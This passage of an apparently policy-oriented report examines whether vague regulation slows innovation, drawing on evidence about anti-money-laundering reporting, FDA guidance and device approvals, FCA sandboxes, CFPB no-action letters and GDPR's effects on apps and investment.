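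The car insurer would react to a larger penalty in much the same way. When *s* is 20, doubling the penalty to £200,000 raises its spending on review from £73,500 to about £83,000. If the insurer knows the threshold, doubling the penalty changes nothing, because it already spends exactly enough. Large fines therefore make honest firms overspend only when they don't know the threshold.

Takáts compared the model with American figures:

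- Total fines and restitution for money laundering, including those on individuals, rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Fines by FinCEN, the Treasury agency that collects the reports, went from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004.
- The yearly number of suspicious activity reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004.
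- Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount of money laundered were roughly flat.

FinCEN complained in 2005 of "defensive filing". It feared that banks had come to think the way to avoid trouble was to file more reports, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

These figures fit the model, but they are a weak test of it. Takáts calls the evidence scattered and offers the policy lessons, which include lower fines and a fee for each report, only as suggestions. The data are a few national totals over less than a decade, with no comparison group. Midway through that period, the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed both the law and investigators' priorities. The prosecution figures also count only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so they would leave out a drug dealer whom police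 found through a bank's report but whose main conviction was for trafficking.

The figures also show the effect of larger fines, not of vaguer wording. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) comes closer to testing the wording. It examines what happened after the US and European countries moved from fixed reporting rules to a risk-based system, partly to reduce excessive reporting. In most countries the number of reports rose and their quality fell, because banks and others feared penalties for missing something. In the Netherlands reports were fewer and more useful, which Unger and van Waarden attribute to differences in legal institutions and culture. Vague duties don't seem to produce defensive reporting unless firms also fear the people who enforce them.

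In Italy, inspections led banks to report more suspicious transactions, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at banks that the authorities inspected with changes at other banks. The increase was especially large when the authorities followed up with some kind of intervention. Some Italian banks had probably been reporting too little, which is also possible in the model.

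The number of reports filed in the United States kept growing, from about 840,000 in 2014 to more than 1.1 million in 2019 (Gao, 2022). It is unclear from the count alone whether banks have become more vigilant or more frightened.

### Why firms follow guidance they could ignore

Banks that file doubtful reports are responding to a legal duty, but firms also ask regulators for guidance that isn't binding and then treat it as if it were. To learn why, the Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo interviewed 135 people for *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019). They came from eight areas of US regulation, including medicines, the environment, banking and workplace safety. Just under half worked in industry, about a quarter worked in government agencies, and most of the rest came from campaign groups and unions.

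Parrillo found four pressures on firms to follow guidance. The strongest is on firms that need permission in advance. A drug company may spend $100 million on trials before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether they were the right trials. Departing from the FDA's guidance is legal, but a former senior official said companies should be grateful to learn what the agency wants before they spend the money.

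Firms that deal with an agency repeatedly also want to keep its goodwill. A company with thirty approved drugs may give way on a small point of guidance for fear that officials will look harder at everything else it does. This fear affects what companies do even when it has no basis. Several interviewees thought it was exaggerated, and one said that the FDA staff who review new drugs often don't know about a company's disputes with other parts of the agency.

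Pressure also comes from inside the firm, where specialists in compliance and regulatory affairs, many of them not lawyers, usually decide what to do with new guidance. Their job is to stay on good terms with the agency, and the difference between guidance and law means little to them. A former senior Federal Reserve official said that bank compliance officers want to know what they have to do to comply, whatever kind of document it comes from.

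Finally, firms fear enforcement, even when they expect to win. An investigation takes up managers' time, and the publicity can cost more than the fine. Parrillo cites research on share prices which found that, in accounting fraud cases, companies lost about seven times as much in value as they later paid in penalties and damages. The effect is much smaller when the victims are not customers or investors, as with most pollution. An insurer accused of cheating claimants would be closer to the fraud cases.

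Guidance has less effect where these pressures are weak. Many small employers rarely see a workplace safety inspector, and they pay less attention to the safety agency's guidance than large firms do.

People in industry mostly wanted agencies to stick to their guidance. Coleen Klasmeier, who led the FDA practice at the law firm Sidley Austin, said that companies usually complained about FDA reviewers for straying from the guidance, and much less often for applying it too rigidly. A former FDA official summed up drug companies' attitude as "tell me what to do, and I'll do it".

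Parrillo's interviews are better evidence of how these pressures work than of how common they are. Parrillo started with contacts of a federal advisory body and asked each interviewee to suggest others, so the sample leans towards well-connected experts. Of the 100 interviewees outside the agencies, 58 had once worked in one. Parrillo reports what people said about each pressure but doesn't count how many firms felt it.

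The interviews also complicate one of Baker and Raskolnikov's results. In their model, a firm that needs permission from a cautious regulator benefits from vaguer law. The regulator might settle on an easy interpretation, and a very strict one hurts the firm no more than a slightly strict one, because the regulator refuses either way. Yet drug companies, which need permission more than almost anyone, strongly want detail. This is probably because a refusal costs them more. A firm that has only filled in a form can gamble on an easy interpretation, but one that has already paid for trials would rather know what the regulator requires.

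### Winning the argument inside the firm

An uncertain rule also gives a firm's lawyers a reason to block projects. Suppose a manager at the car insurer wants to launch the claims tool and asks the legal department whether the planned review is adequate. A lawyer who says yes may be blamed if the regulator disagrees, while one who says no loses little, because nobody can prove that the cancelled project would have been lawful. If the rule requires a trained handler to read every refusal, the manager only needs to show that the handlers are in place.

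A former consultant and product manager in consumer finance told Parrillo that the people who run a bank's business lines are neither for nor against regulation. They want to know what they can and cannot do so that they can design a product within those limits, and it drives them "crazy" when a compliance officer working from guidance replies that "it depends".

Compliance staff want firm rules for the opposite purpose, to stop projects. An environmental lawyer at a Fortune 100 company disliked announcements that an agency would treat some violations as a low priority, though they looked like good news for industry. After such an announcement, the lawyer could no longer tell colleagues that "rules are rules". Klasmeier similarly said that lawyers struggle to make a company comply unless they can point to something as specific as a speed limit. Both accounts are anecdotes, but they come from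 people who have had these arguments. They explain why colleagues who disagree about a project can both ask the regulator for detail.

### Moving the blame

A firm that follows a regulator's instructions can blame the instructions if something goes wrong. A bank that reports a suspicious transfer has handed the decision to the authorities, and if the customer later proves to be a criminal, the bank has a record of its warning. FinCEN has complained about banks doing roughly this, a practice known as defensive filing.

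There is little direct evidence that firms ask for specific rules in order to have someone else to blame, since few managers will admit this to an interviewer. A firm that only wanted to avoid fines might also ask for them. The two motives can be told apart when a firm's lawyers have no doubt that a method is legal but the firm still asks the regulator to approve it. In that case the firm probably wants the protection of a safe harbor, and a clearer description of its duties will not satisfy it.

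### Binding competitors

There is much stronger evidence that firms want rules because of how the rules affect their competitors. Eric Schaeffer, who ran civil enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), told Parrillo that companies in settlement talks would ask whether the agency would require the same of everyone else in the industry. Adam Kushner, who later held the same post, told companies that they might find the penalty policy arbitrary but it was equally arbitrary for all of them, and said that industry understood this.

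Firms also try to hold competitors to the rules. Makers of household appliances buy and test one another's products to check that they meet energy-efficiency requirements, and have occasionally reported one another to the government. When refrigerator manufacturers learned that a competitor was running a required test less strictly than they were, they protested loudly, and the Department of Energy issued guidance to make everyone run the test the same way.

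Wanting equal treatment is not improper, and Parrillo regards it as a legitimate reason for agencies to be consistent, but it affects which rules firms ask for. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, argues that calls for legal certainty are seldom neutral and often disguise a dispute over who gains. A rule that a person must review every refused claim costs little to an insurer that already employs hundreds of claims handlers, but it could ruin a start-up that planned to compete by employing almost none. Both companies could truthfully say they want clarity while opposing each other's draft rule. A firm that wants its competitors held to the same rule won't be content with a private letter from the regulator, however precise, because the letter doesn't bind anyone else.

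### Gaining time

Asking for a rule can also delay compliance, as the European executives who asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act openly hoped. Parrillo's interviews suggest that this motive is far from universal. Many of the companies involved wanted a quick answer, and some cared more about getting one than about what it was. James Conrad, a consultant and former lawyer for the chemical industry's trade association, said that firms want above all to avoid investing in something and then having to switch.

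Whether delay helps a firm depends on what it is allowed to do while it waits. A carmaker cannot ship a new model until the EPA certifies its emissions, so a delay of a year or two may let a competitor get ahead. A paper mill that applies on time to renew its permit can keep operating under the old one until the agency decides. One former EPA official said mills could therefore push back against the agency in ways that carmakers wouldn't risk.

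AI deployers include both kinds of firm. A bank that already uses a credit-scoring system, and is allowed to keep using it until the rules are ready, is like the mill. A hospital whose lawyers will not approve a diagnostic tool without clearer rules is like the carmaker, and has no reason to want the regulator to move slowly.

### Small firms and exposed managers

Large firms can buy some clarity for themselves. Suppose a law firm offers the car insurer a £15,000 study of past decisions that would reduce *s* from 20 to 5. The insurer's expected cost would fall from £85,500 to £62,300, so the study is worth buying. The same study would save only about £2,300 for an insurer with a tenth of the business, and a threshold, penalty and *s* all a tenth as large. The small insurer therefore doesn't buy it and faces the vague law as it stands, unless the regulator publishes something specific that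 everyone can read for free.

Small firms without compliance staff sometimes share an outside expert. Parrillo found that doctors' practices rarely employ compliance staff but often hire billing companies, which learn the government's highly technical guidance on Medicare claims and apply it for many practices. Small water utilities and appliance sellers also rely on outside specialists. A small deployer may turn to the supplier of its AI system in the same way, though a supplier trying to make a sale is not an ideal source of advice on whether to use the product.

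Not every small firm wants specific rules. One lawyer told Parrillo that people often say the US workplace safety agency inspects each employer about once every seventy years on average. A firm inspected that rarely may reasonably decide that ignoring the law is cheapest, whether the law is vague or clear. Specific rules most benefit small firms that expect scrutiny but cannot afford advice, such as a small lender that a financial regulator examines regularly.

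Managers who are personally liable may want specific rules more than their employers do. Baker and Raskolnikov note that managers who dislike risk may impose that preference on the firm. A large insurer makes many such decisions and can treat an occasional penalty as a cost of business, but the manager responsible can't spread the risk to their career in the same way. In the worked example, when *s* is 20, the insurer's best level of spending leaves a 12% chance of a penalty. A manager who would tolerate only a 1% chance has to spend about £96,500 of the insurer's money on review, nearly as much as the penalty itself. If the threshold were known, the same manager could avoid the penalty by spending £50,000.

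British senior managers, whom the FCA can penalise for failing to take "reasonable steps", face a choice of this kind. Parrillo did not study personal liability, but the regulatory affairs staff in the interviews are in a similar position, because their standing in the firm depends on the regulator's opinion of them. Klasmeier said they regard any disagreement with the FDA as failure, and thought they would rarely ask the agency for an exception to its guidance, even when the company's lawyers considered one perfectly lawful.

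## Does clarity from a regulator bring products to market faster?

The drug companies in Parrillo's interviews wanted to know the FDA's requirements before they paid for trials. If that knowledge matters as much as they think, products should reach the market sooner once a regulator has explained what it requires. Medical devices offer a good test because the FDA records when each firm applied for approval and when it succeeded, and has published detailed instructions for some types of device but not others.

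### The cost of going first

A high-risk device, such as a pacemaker or an artificial heart valve, needs "premarket approval" from the FDA, which reviews clinical trials and other tests before deciding. The Harvard economist Ariel Stern studied how long this takes in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017). An earlier version in Stern's doctoral thesis, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), describes the data more fully.

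The data cover 847 devices whose makers applied between 1977 and 2007. The FDA sorts devices into narrow types by design and use, and gives each type a product code. Silicone breast implants are one type, and drug-eluting stents, small tubes that hold an artery open and release a drug, are another. The devices fall under 249 codes, so Stern could see which firm came first with each type and which followed.

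Stern compared the first device under each code, the pioneer, with the first device whose maker applied after the FDA had approved the pioneer, because earlier applicants had no finished case to learn from. The comparison covered 342 devices and adjusted for medical speciality, year, priority treatment and the applicant's number of previous approvals. Pioneers waited 7.2 months, or 34%, longer. Stern found no clear trend among later devices, so only pioneers faced the delay.

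Drugs showed the opposite pattern. Across 693 drugs, each later place in the order of entry added about 2% to the approval time. Nearly all drug makers run the same three phases of trials, and the FDA has long experience of reviewing them. Device trials vary much more, and a maker may not know how large a trial the agency will want. Stern cites Acorn Cardiovascular, which believed in 2002 that it was close to approval for a device that shrinks enlarged hearts. The FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

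A pioneer had its market to itself for 3.8 years on average, so a 7.2-month delay equaled about 16% of that period. Stern estimates that tying up capital for that long adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a device to market. Kaplow's point that a precedent turns part of a standard into a rule seems to apply here, except that the pioneer bears the cost of setting the precedent, which its competitors can then use for free.

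### New technology or missing instructions

Pioneers might also wait longer because reviewers need time to understand an unfamiliar technology, and clearer instructions would do little to shorten that wait. To separate the two explanations, Stern sorted 183 heart devices into eight groups by function, including pacemakers, stents and replacement valves. Each group has several product codes, because the FDA creates a new code when a design changes enough.

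Implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms with electrical pulses, show why this helps. The FDA approved the first one in 1984. From 1997, it gave new codes to some later designs, such as those with two electrodes in the heart. The first device under such a code formally counted as a pioneer, although reviewers had known the basic technology for more than a decade.

The first device under a new code waited five to seven months longer for approval, whether or not its function was new. Being the first device with a given function added no further delay, though it should have if unfamiliar technology were the cause. Stern concluded that approval times were largely unrelated to technical novelty.

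The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. With only eight functions, the estimate for novelty has a margin of error of about eleven months either way, and a delay of nine months would also fit the data. A new code can also involve more than paperwork, since a second electrode can raise a safety question that the first did not. The test makes it less likely that new machines simply confused reviewers, but it doesn't prove that reviewers lacked agreed instructions.

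### After the FDA published guidance

Stern's more direct evidence comes from four guidance documents on heart devices, which the FDA published between 2008 and 2010. They set out how the agency would evaluate devices under nine product codes. For drug-eluting stents, the guidance came six years after the first application. By then, five makers had applied and the FDA had approved four of their products. The table gives the unadjusted average approval times.

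| Heart device | Guidance published | Approval time before | Approval time after | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | March 2008 | 15.4 months | 8.8 months | 9 |
| Catheter ablation devices | August 2008 | 14.3 months | 9.4 months | 7 |
| Heart valves | January 2010 | 11.8 months | 9.0 months | 6 |
| Intravascular stents | April 2010 | 13.5 months | 8.0 months | 42 |

Approval became faster in all four groups. After adjusting for differences between the applications, Stern estimated that guidance shortened approval by 6.1 to 10.1 months, depending on the method. The lowest estimate, a 41% reduction, comes from matching each device with two similar heart devices of types that had no guidance.

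Only 15 of the 64 applications came after the guidance. The FDA also chose which devices to write about, and it wrote after reviewing several of each type. By then its reviewers had probably learned what to look for and might have worked faster even without the guidance. Stern matched devices on factors like the number of earlier applications, but nobody can match on what the reviewers had learned.

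The data may also be missing some slow cases. Stern ended the main data set with applications from 2007, so that even slow ones had time to finish. The guidance came later, so the test had to use more recent applications, and it could not include those still waiting for approval. Leaving them out would make approval after guidance look faster than it was. The matched devices from the same years have the same problem, which is a reason to prefer the estimate of 6.1 months.

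The most important limit of Stern's data is that they measure time only from when the firm applies. Guidance that asks for a longer trial could delay the application by a year and still shorten the review. Guidance could also save a firm from a false start like Acorn's, and then the total time saved would be larger than the data show. The data also omit devices that firms abandoned along the way. Guidance probably sped up the FDA's reviews, but patients did not necessarily get the devices sooner.

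Stern recommends that the FDA publish guidance earlier, but the evidence that guidance helps comes from documents the agency wrote after years of experience with each device. Guidance would help the first applicant most if it came before that application, when the FDA would know least about what to ask for.

Stern also checked whether the pioneer's delay put off small firms. Among makers of heart devices, small independent private companies made up 7% to 17% of pioneers and 14% to 23% of later entrants, depending on how strictly Stern defined them. The gap is borderline significant under two definitions and could easily be chance under the third. It could reflect firms short of money avoiding going first because approval takes longer, or being unable to afford to develop a new type of device. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, a review of the EU's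 rules on medical software, applies Stern's distinction and reports that a lack of knowledge can also keep firms, especially start-ups, out of the market.

### When the FDA asks for less

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, found much larger effects from a different kind of change. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers generally need premarket approval for a Class III device, usually have to show that a Class II device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and generally only have to register for Class I. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, getting a device through the FDA's process cost an average of $75 million for Class III and $24 million for Class II.

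The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower class. Rogers studied 12 types that went from Class III to Class II, such as soft contact lenses, and 56 that went from Class II to Class I. Rogers compared each type before and after its move with similar types, over the same years, that the FDA had left alone or moved much later.

After device types moved from Class III to Class II, patent filings and device submissions rose by between 140% and 337%, depending on the comparison group. The number of new firms submitting a device rose by 600%, from a very low base of one per device type every ten years, on average, to about seven. Firms with the least experience of the FDA's process increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced.

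The move from Class II to Class I had smaller effects on innovation. Patent filings rose by 62%, but the comparison Rogers considers most reliable could not rule out chance. The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%, and the price of outpatient procedures using the devices fell by 32%.

Rogers found no clear change in serious injuries and deaths after the FDA moved devices from Class III to Class II, though hospital admissions may have risen. After devices moved from Class II to Class I, admissions were 61% to 71% lower than they would otherwise have been. Rogers attributes this largely to the threat of lawsuits. Class II clearance had given makers a legal defence against injured patients' claims, and losing it gave them more reason to build safe products. The improvement was greatest among large firms, which cannot escape damages by going bankrupt. These results apply only to fairly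 safe, established devices, because the FDA chose which types to move partly for their good safety records.

Firms that want clearer rules might be tempted to cite these figures, but the FDA did not explain the same duty better. It replaced the duty with a lighter one. The difference is hard to see from outside. The car insurer in the earlier example switches off a claims tool that would save it £80,000 a year, because the duty to review claims is too vague. A regulator could get the tool switched on in two ways:

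- It could fix the requirement at exactly £50,000 of review. The insurer would then gain £30,000 a year.
- It could leave the duty just as vague but lower the lawyers' best guess of what it requires from £50,000 to £20,000. The insurer would spend £43,500 on review, expect to pay about £12,000 in penalties, and gain about £24,500 a year.

A researcher who counted launches would see the same result in both cases. For claimants, though, the law would require £50,000 of review in one case and probably much less in the other. A move to a lower class may also bring some clarity, because a maker that can copy the tests for an existing product knows better what the FDA wants. Rogers's design measures the combined effect and cannot isolate the part that came from clarity.

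Unlike clearer rules, lighter rules can also leave customers knowing less about a product's quality. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compared medical devices in the United States with those in the EU, where makers had to do less testing before sale. It found that American testing delayed products but gave buyers useful information about quality. In the paper's model, American requirements were about as strict as they should be, and the EU would have gained from more testing.

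### Testing under supervision

A regulator can also give certainty to one firm at a time. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a new product on a limited number of real customers while the regulator watches. The FCA announced the first one in 2015, and more than 50 countries have since copied it.

To enter the British sandbox, a firm has to show that its product is a genuine innovation that would benefit UK consumers, and that the firm needs the FCA's help. The FCA gives each successful applicant a case officer, who helps design the test, explains which rules apply and guides the firm through the paperwork for authorisation. The firm then tests the product for six months under limits, reports regularly, submits a final report and can apply for permanent authorisation. The FCA does not insure customers against a product that fails, so they bear that risk.

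Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, examined whether entering the FCA's sandbox helped firms raise money. Between 2016 and 2019 the FCA accepted 118 of 375 applicants, in five groups. The main analysis follows 56 young companies from 2014 to mid-2019. Because the groups entered at different times, the researchers could compare firms already in the sandbox with later entrants, which the FCA also judged worth helping.

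Firms that entered raised about 15% more capital over the next two years than firms still waiting, or about $700,000 at the size of the average deal. Their chance of raising money in any given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, from a base of 6.1%. This increase is easier to interpret than the 15%, because firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and a percentage change in an amount that is usually zero depends heavily on the statistical method. The researchers report that other methods gave similar results.

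They also compared 54 sandbox firms with 158 similar firms that never entered, and again found an increase of about 15%. Roughly 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating in 2022, against 60% of the others.

The gains were larger for small and young firms, and the extra money came especially from foreign investors and from investors new to the firm. These investors know least about a start-up, so they learn most from the fact that a regulator is watching it. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed less help with the rules. Both patterns suggest that the sandbox works partly by reducing uncertainty about the law. But investors may also have treated admission as a sign of quality, and the study cannot fully separate the two effects.

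Raising more capital does not necessarily mean launching sooner. Participants told the FCA that authorisation was simpler and faster with a case officer's help, but the study did not measure time to launch. Ojeda Plasencia (2023), a master's thesis, found no significant effect of sandboxes on equity funding for financial technology firms between 2013 and 2021. A thesis deserves less weight than the British study, but both results could be right if sandboxes moved money to the chosen firms from others without increasing investment in the industry as a whole.

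### Live testing of AI

The FCA has applied the same idea to AI systems that firms deploy with real customers. The FCA's *AI Live Testing* (2025) set out plans for two groups of about five to ten firms each, with work on the first to begin in October 2025. About fifty applied, far more than the planned number of places, though the FCA said it might take more.

In the 67 responses to the FCA's proposal, many firms said that their AI projects worked in trials and then stalled, partly because of uncertainty about the rules and partly because they lacked skilled staff. Some did not want to be the first to use AI in a sensitive area, the position Stern's device pioneers were in. Firms also asked questions that a general duty does not answer, such as whether a model that is right 90% of the time is good enough or has to be better than the employee it replaces.

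Some respondents wanted "regulatory comfort", perhaps as guidance addressed to the individual firm. They also wanted the testing kept separate from ordinary supervision, so that a firm could admit to a problem without prompting an investigation. Participants in the programme get the regulator's attention and examine the system's performance with it, but they are still subject to the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime.

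Others were less clear about what they needed. Many asked the FCA to support industry standards for AI, but most did not say what these should cover. Some suggested that the FCA explain how its expectations apply to AI, but did not say where this would help. A regulator cannot easily give clear answers when firms have not yet worked out what to ask, and working together on one real system may be a better way to work that out.

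The FCA promised to publish an evaluation after about twelve months. It can describe what firms learned but cannot measure how much faster they launched, because it covers ten to twenty firms, chosen to represent different uses, with no comparison group. It will probably be most useful to other deployers as a source of worked examples like those the FCA published in October 2026.

### A letter for one lender

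In a no-action letter, a regulator's staff tell a firm that they do not currently intend to recommend enforcement action against it for a described practice. The letter does not change the law, and the staff can withdraw it.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued its first no-action letter in September 2017 to Upstart, an online lender. Upstart's machine learning model used information that lenders traditionally ignored, such as an applicant's education and work history. American law forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, among other characteristics, and a lender may break the law even if its model uses neither as an input, because other information, such as an applicant's university, may reveal a good deal about their race. The CFPB's staff said they did not presently intend to act against Upstart under that law. In return, Upstart agreed to test its model for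 unfair effects and share the results.

In 2019 the CFPB published some of these results. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a model that used only traditional information, and its average interest rate was 16% lower. Upstart produced the figures itself under a plan it had agreed with the regulator. They suggest that the model widened access to credit, but they do not show that the letter did, because Upstart had been making loans since 2014.

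The letter also covered only action by the CFPB, so a state official or a borrower could still sue Upstart over differences in its prices. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, tested those prices with invented applicants who differed only in their university. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,500 more over the life of a loan than one from New York University. Other lenders gained even less from the letter, because the CFPB made clear that it was not endorsing any particular kind of data or model.

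Upstart received a second letter from the CFPB in 2020, and in 2022 asked the agency to end it. The company wanted to add many new variables to its model, and the letter required it to give the regulator time to review them first. Upstart preferred to give up the letter's protection and change the model immediately. The CFPB agreed, and later that year it abolished the policy under which it had issued the letters. The letter had given Upstart certainty about an earlier version of its model, but it delayed the updates that the company was constantly making.

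### Approving changes in advance

Normally, a company that significantly changes an approved device has to apply to the FDA again, which discourages the makers of AI devices from retraining their models on new data. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews planned changes together with the device, so the company can make them later without applying again. Congress authorized these plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on using them for AI devices two years later.

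In a plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Suppose a hospital uses software that looks for strokes on scans from three brands of scanner. The plan might let the maker add a fourth if the software finds at least 95% of strokes on 500 scans from the new machine. Once the software passes, the maker can release the update without another application. The plan doesn't apply if the software fails, or if the maker wants it to look for tumours as well.

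In February 2020, before the law existed, the FDA authorised an early plan for Caption Guidance, software that shows a nurse with no ultrasound training how to move the probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The maker expected to improve its algorithm as it gathered more scans, and the plan covered how it would make and check those improvements.

Only a small minority of the more than a thousand entries on the FDA's public list of AI devices have a plan. Many of the devices reached the market before the law changed. A plan also takes work, because the maker has to predict its updates and commit to a pass mark for each, and the FDA has more to review at the start. Makers that expect frequent updates have the most reason to ask for a plan, so if their updates later prove faster than other companies', part of the difference will come from the kind of company that asks for one.

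### Regulators choose whom they help

Nearly all the evidence on help for individual firms has the same problem. The FCA picks innovative companies for its sandbox, and companies that a regulator considers promising might have raised more money anyway. Cornelli and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing early entrants with later ones, and found few differences between the groups in age, location or revenue. They still warn that entry is not random. A firm may apply just when its product is ready for investors, and would then have raised some of the money without the sandbox.

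Selection can also exaggerate how much the same help would do for other firms. The FCA admits firms that need support, so a sandbox probably does more for them than it would for a large bank with its own lawyers. Companies also presumably ask for change where they expect to gain most from it. Rogers excluded from the main analysis device types that the FDA had moved at a company's request, and found that their long-run rise in patents was more than twice as large as that of types the FDA had moved on its own initiative.

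If investors treat admission to the FCA's sandbox as a mark of quality, rejected firms may also find it harder to raise money than if there had been no sandbox. The FCA does not publish the names of rejected applicants, so researchers cannot track them, and some may be in the comparison group of firms that never entered. Filling scarce places by lottery among suitable applicants would be fairer, and it would let researchers measure how much the sandbox helps.

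## When privacy law slows innovation, is vagueness the cause?

With medical devices, researchers could compare approvals before and after the regulator explained what it wanted. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead began, in May 2018, by placing broad duties on almost every company that handles data about people in the EU, in terms that courts and regulators had barely begun to interpret. Economists have since reported fewer new apps, fewer technology suppliers on websites and fewer investments in start-ups. It is hard to show that vagueness caused these declines, which limits how well they support the claim that vague rules will hold back AI.

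### Broad duties and large fines

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and gave companies two years to prepare. The law covers any information about an identifiable person, including cookies, the codes that websites store in a visitor's browser to recognise them. A company needs one of six legal grounds to use such data. It must protect the data "by design and by default", and let people see, correct and delete what it holds about them. National regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

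One of the six grounds is "legitimate interests", which lets a company use data without asking permission if it has a good reason that the person's own interests and rights do not override. For example, a car insurer that wants to test its claims tool on photographs from old claims plainly has a reason, but it cannot look up whether the customers' interests outweigh it. Legitimate interests is a standard in the legal sense, rather than a rule, and regulators discourage companies from relying on it for online tracking.

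Companies outside the EU were also unsure whether the law applied to them, because that depended on what "targeting" people in the EU meant. According to *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022), the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, clarified the term only in November 2018, six months after fines became possible.

### The missing apps

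The largest reported effect is on mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store from mid-2016 to late 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 did in the second quarter of 2018. In the year around the law's start, 1.4 million apps left, about 1.1 million more than usual.

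Launches of new apps fell by 47.2%. The researchers often discovered an app several months after its launch, which made recent launches look too few. To correct for this, they compared quarters by the number of launches they had found after the same length of time.

The apps that left accounted for only about 3% of total usage on average. The drop in launches probably matters more. The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as launches overall, so developers seem to have been poor at predicting which apps would succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps, or 17.5% if developers have a slight ability to predict success. On the other hand, the share of new apps asking for sensitive permissions, such as access to location or contacts, fell from about 50% to 44%,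 partly continuing an earlier trend.

Critics attribute much of the mass exit to Google, which was clearing outdated and low-quality apps from its store around the same time. The number of apps began to fall in late March 2018, eight weeks before the law took effect. Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, compared with about a third on Google's. Janßen and colleagues reply that Google's policy changes came either well before the law or long after it. They also found that apps with sensitive permissions were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as apps without them. But Google was also removing apps that broke its own privacy policies, so that pattern fits both explanations.

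The fall in launches is better established than the exits, because launches also roughly halved on Apple's store. But the study had no comparison group of apps unaffected by the law. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared, while for developers in six distant countries, including India, Japan and Russia, the figure ranged from 37.7% to 50%. The law may have affected developers everywhere, since many have European users, but something else driving out apps worldwide could have produced the same figures.

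### Websites and start-ups

Johnson and colleagues studied the outside companies that websites use to sell advertisements, count visitors or host videos. They scanned more than 27,000 popular sites 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that made them look like French visitors, and recorded which suppliers each page contacted. The average number of suppliers per site fell 15%, from 14.5 just before the law took effect to 12.4 a week later. The total had recovered by the end of the year, though sites still used about 6% fewer advertising suppliers.

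One of the law's purposes was to reduce the number of companies that receive personal data, so this drop was partly a success. But websites mostly kept the biggest suppliers, which was less welcome. When a site that used both Google's advertising service and a rival's dropped one, it kept Google's in 98.9% of cases. A standard index of market concentration, which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares, rose by 17% in a week. Without Google and Facebook, it would have fallen by 6%. Other researchers, who studied the same industry as it appears to an American visitor, also found rising concentration and a dominant role for Google.

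Studies of how GDPR affected start-ups usually compare the EU with the United States. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, measured how investment changed in each region after May 2018 and treated the difference between the two changes as the law's effect. They first estimated that the EU had 17.6% fewer weekly deals than it would have had without the law. Using data from January 2014 to April 2019, they later estimated that monthly deals fell by 26.1%, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher. The fall was about 31% for ventures that depend heavily on data and 30.3% for those up to three years old.

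This method assumes that investment in both regions would have moved together without the law, so an American boom with other causes would look like harm from the law in Europe. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this by also comparing industries that use a lot of personal data with those that use little. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no EU investors fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups. This supports the finding that the law put off some investors, but it covers only one type of deal, not total investment.

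### Costs that arrived on the same day

The GDPR added paperwork, restricted advertising, threatened large fines and left companies unsure what it meant, all at once. Suppose a hobby developer earns €1,500 a year from an app. The law costs the developer €600 in paperwork, €400 in lost advertising income and €600 in legal advice on terms that nobody has interpreted. The total of €1,600 is more than the app earns, so the developer removes it.

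With clear terms, the total cost would have been €1,000 and the app would have survived. It would also have survived with no paperwork, or if it had kept its advertising income. Another developer, whose app earns €900, would have left even if every term had been clear. A researcher who counts exits sees two lost apps and cannot tell that vagueness mattered for only one of them.

The economists' models have the same limitation. In the model Janßen and colleagues use, the law raises the cost of making an app and lowers its revenue. The model has no separate term for uncertainty, so the cost includes any legal advice about an unclear duty. Jia named "compliance uncertainty" as one possible reason for investors' reluctance, alongside the higher cost of collecting and using data, but the comparison of deals measures neither.

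To isolate the effect of vagueness, researchers would need to compare companies that faced the same duties and fines but differed in how well they understood those duties. The GDPR applied the same text to everyone on the same day, so it doesn't by itself provide that comparison, though a few pieces of evidence come closer.

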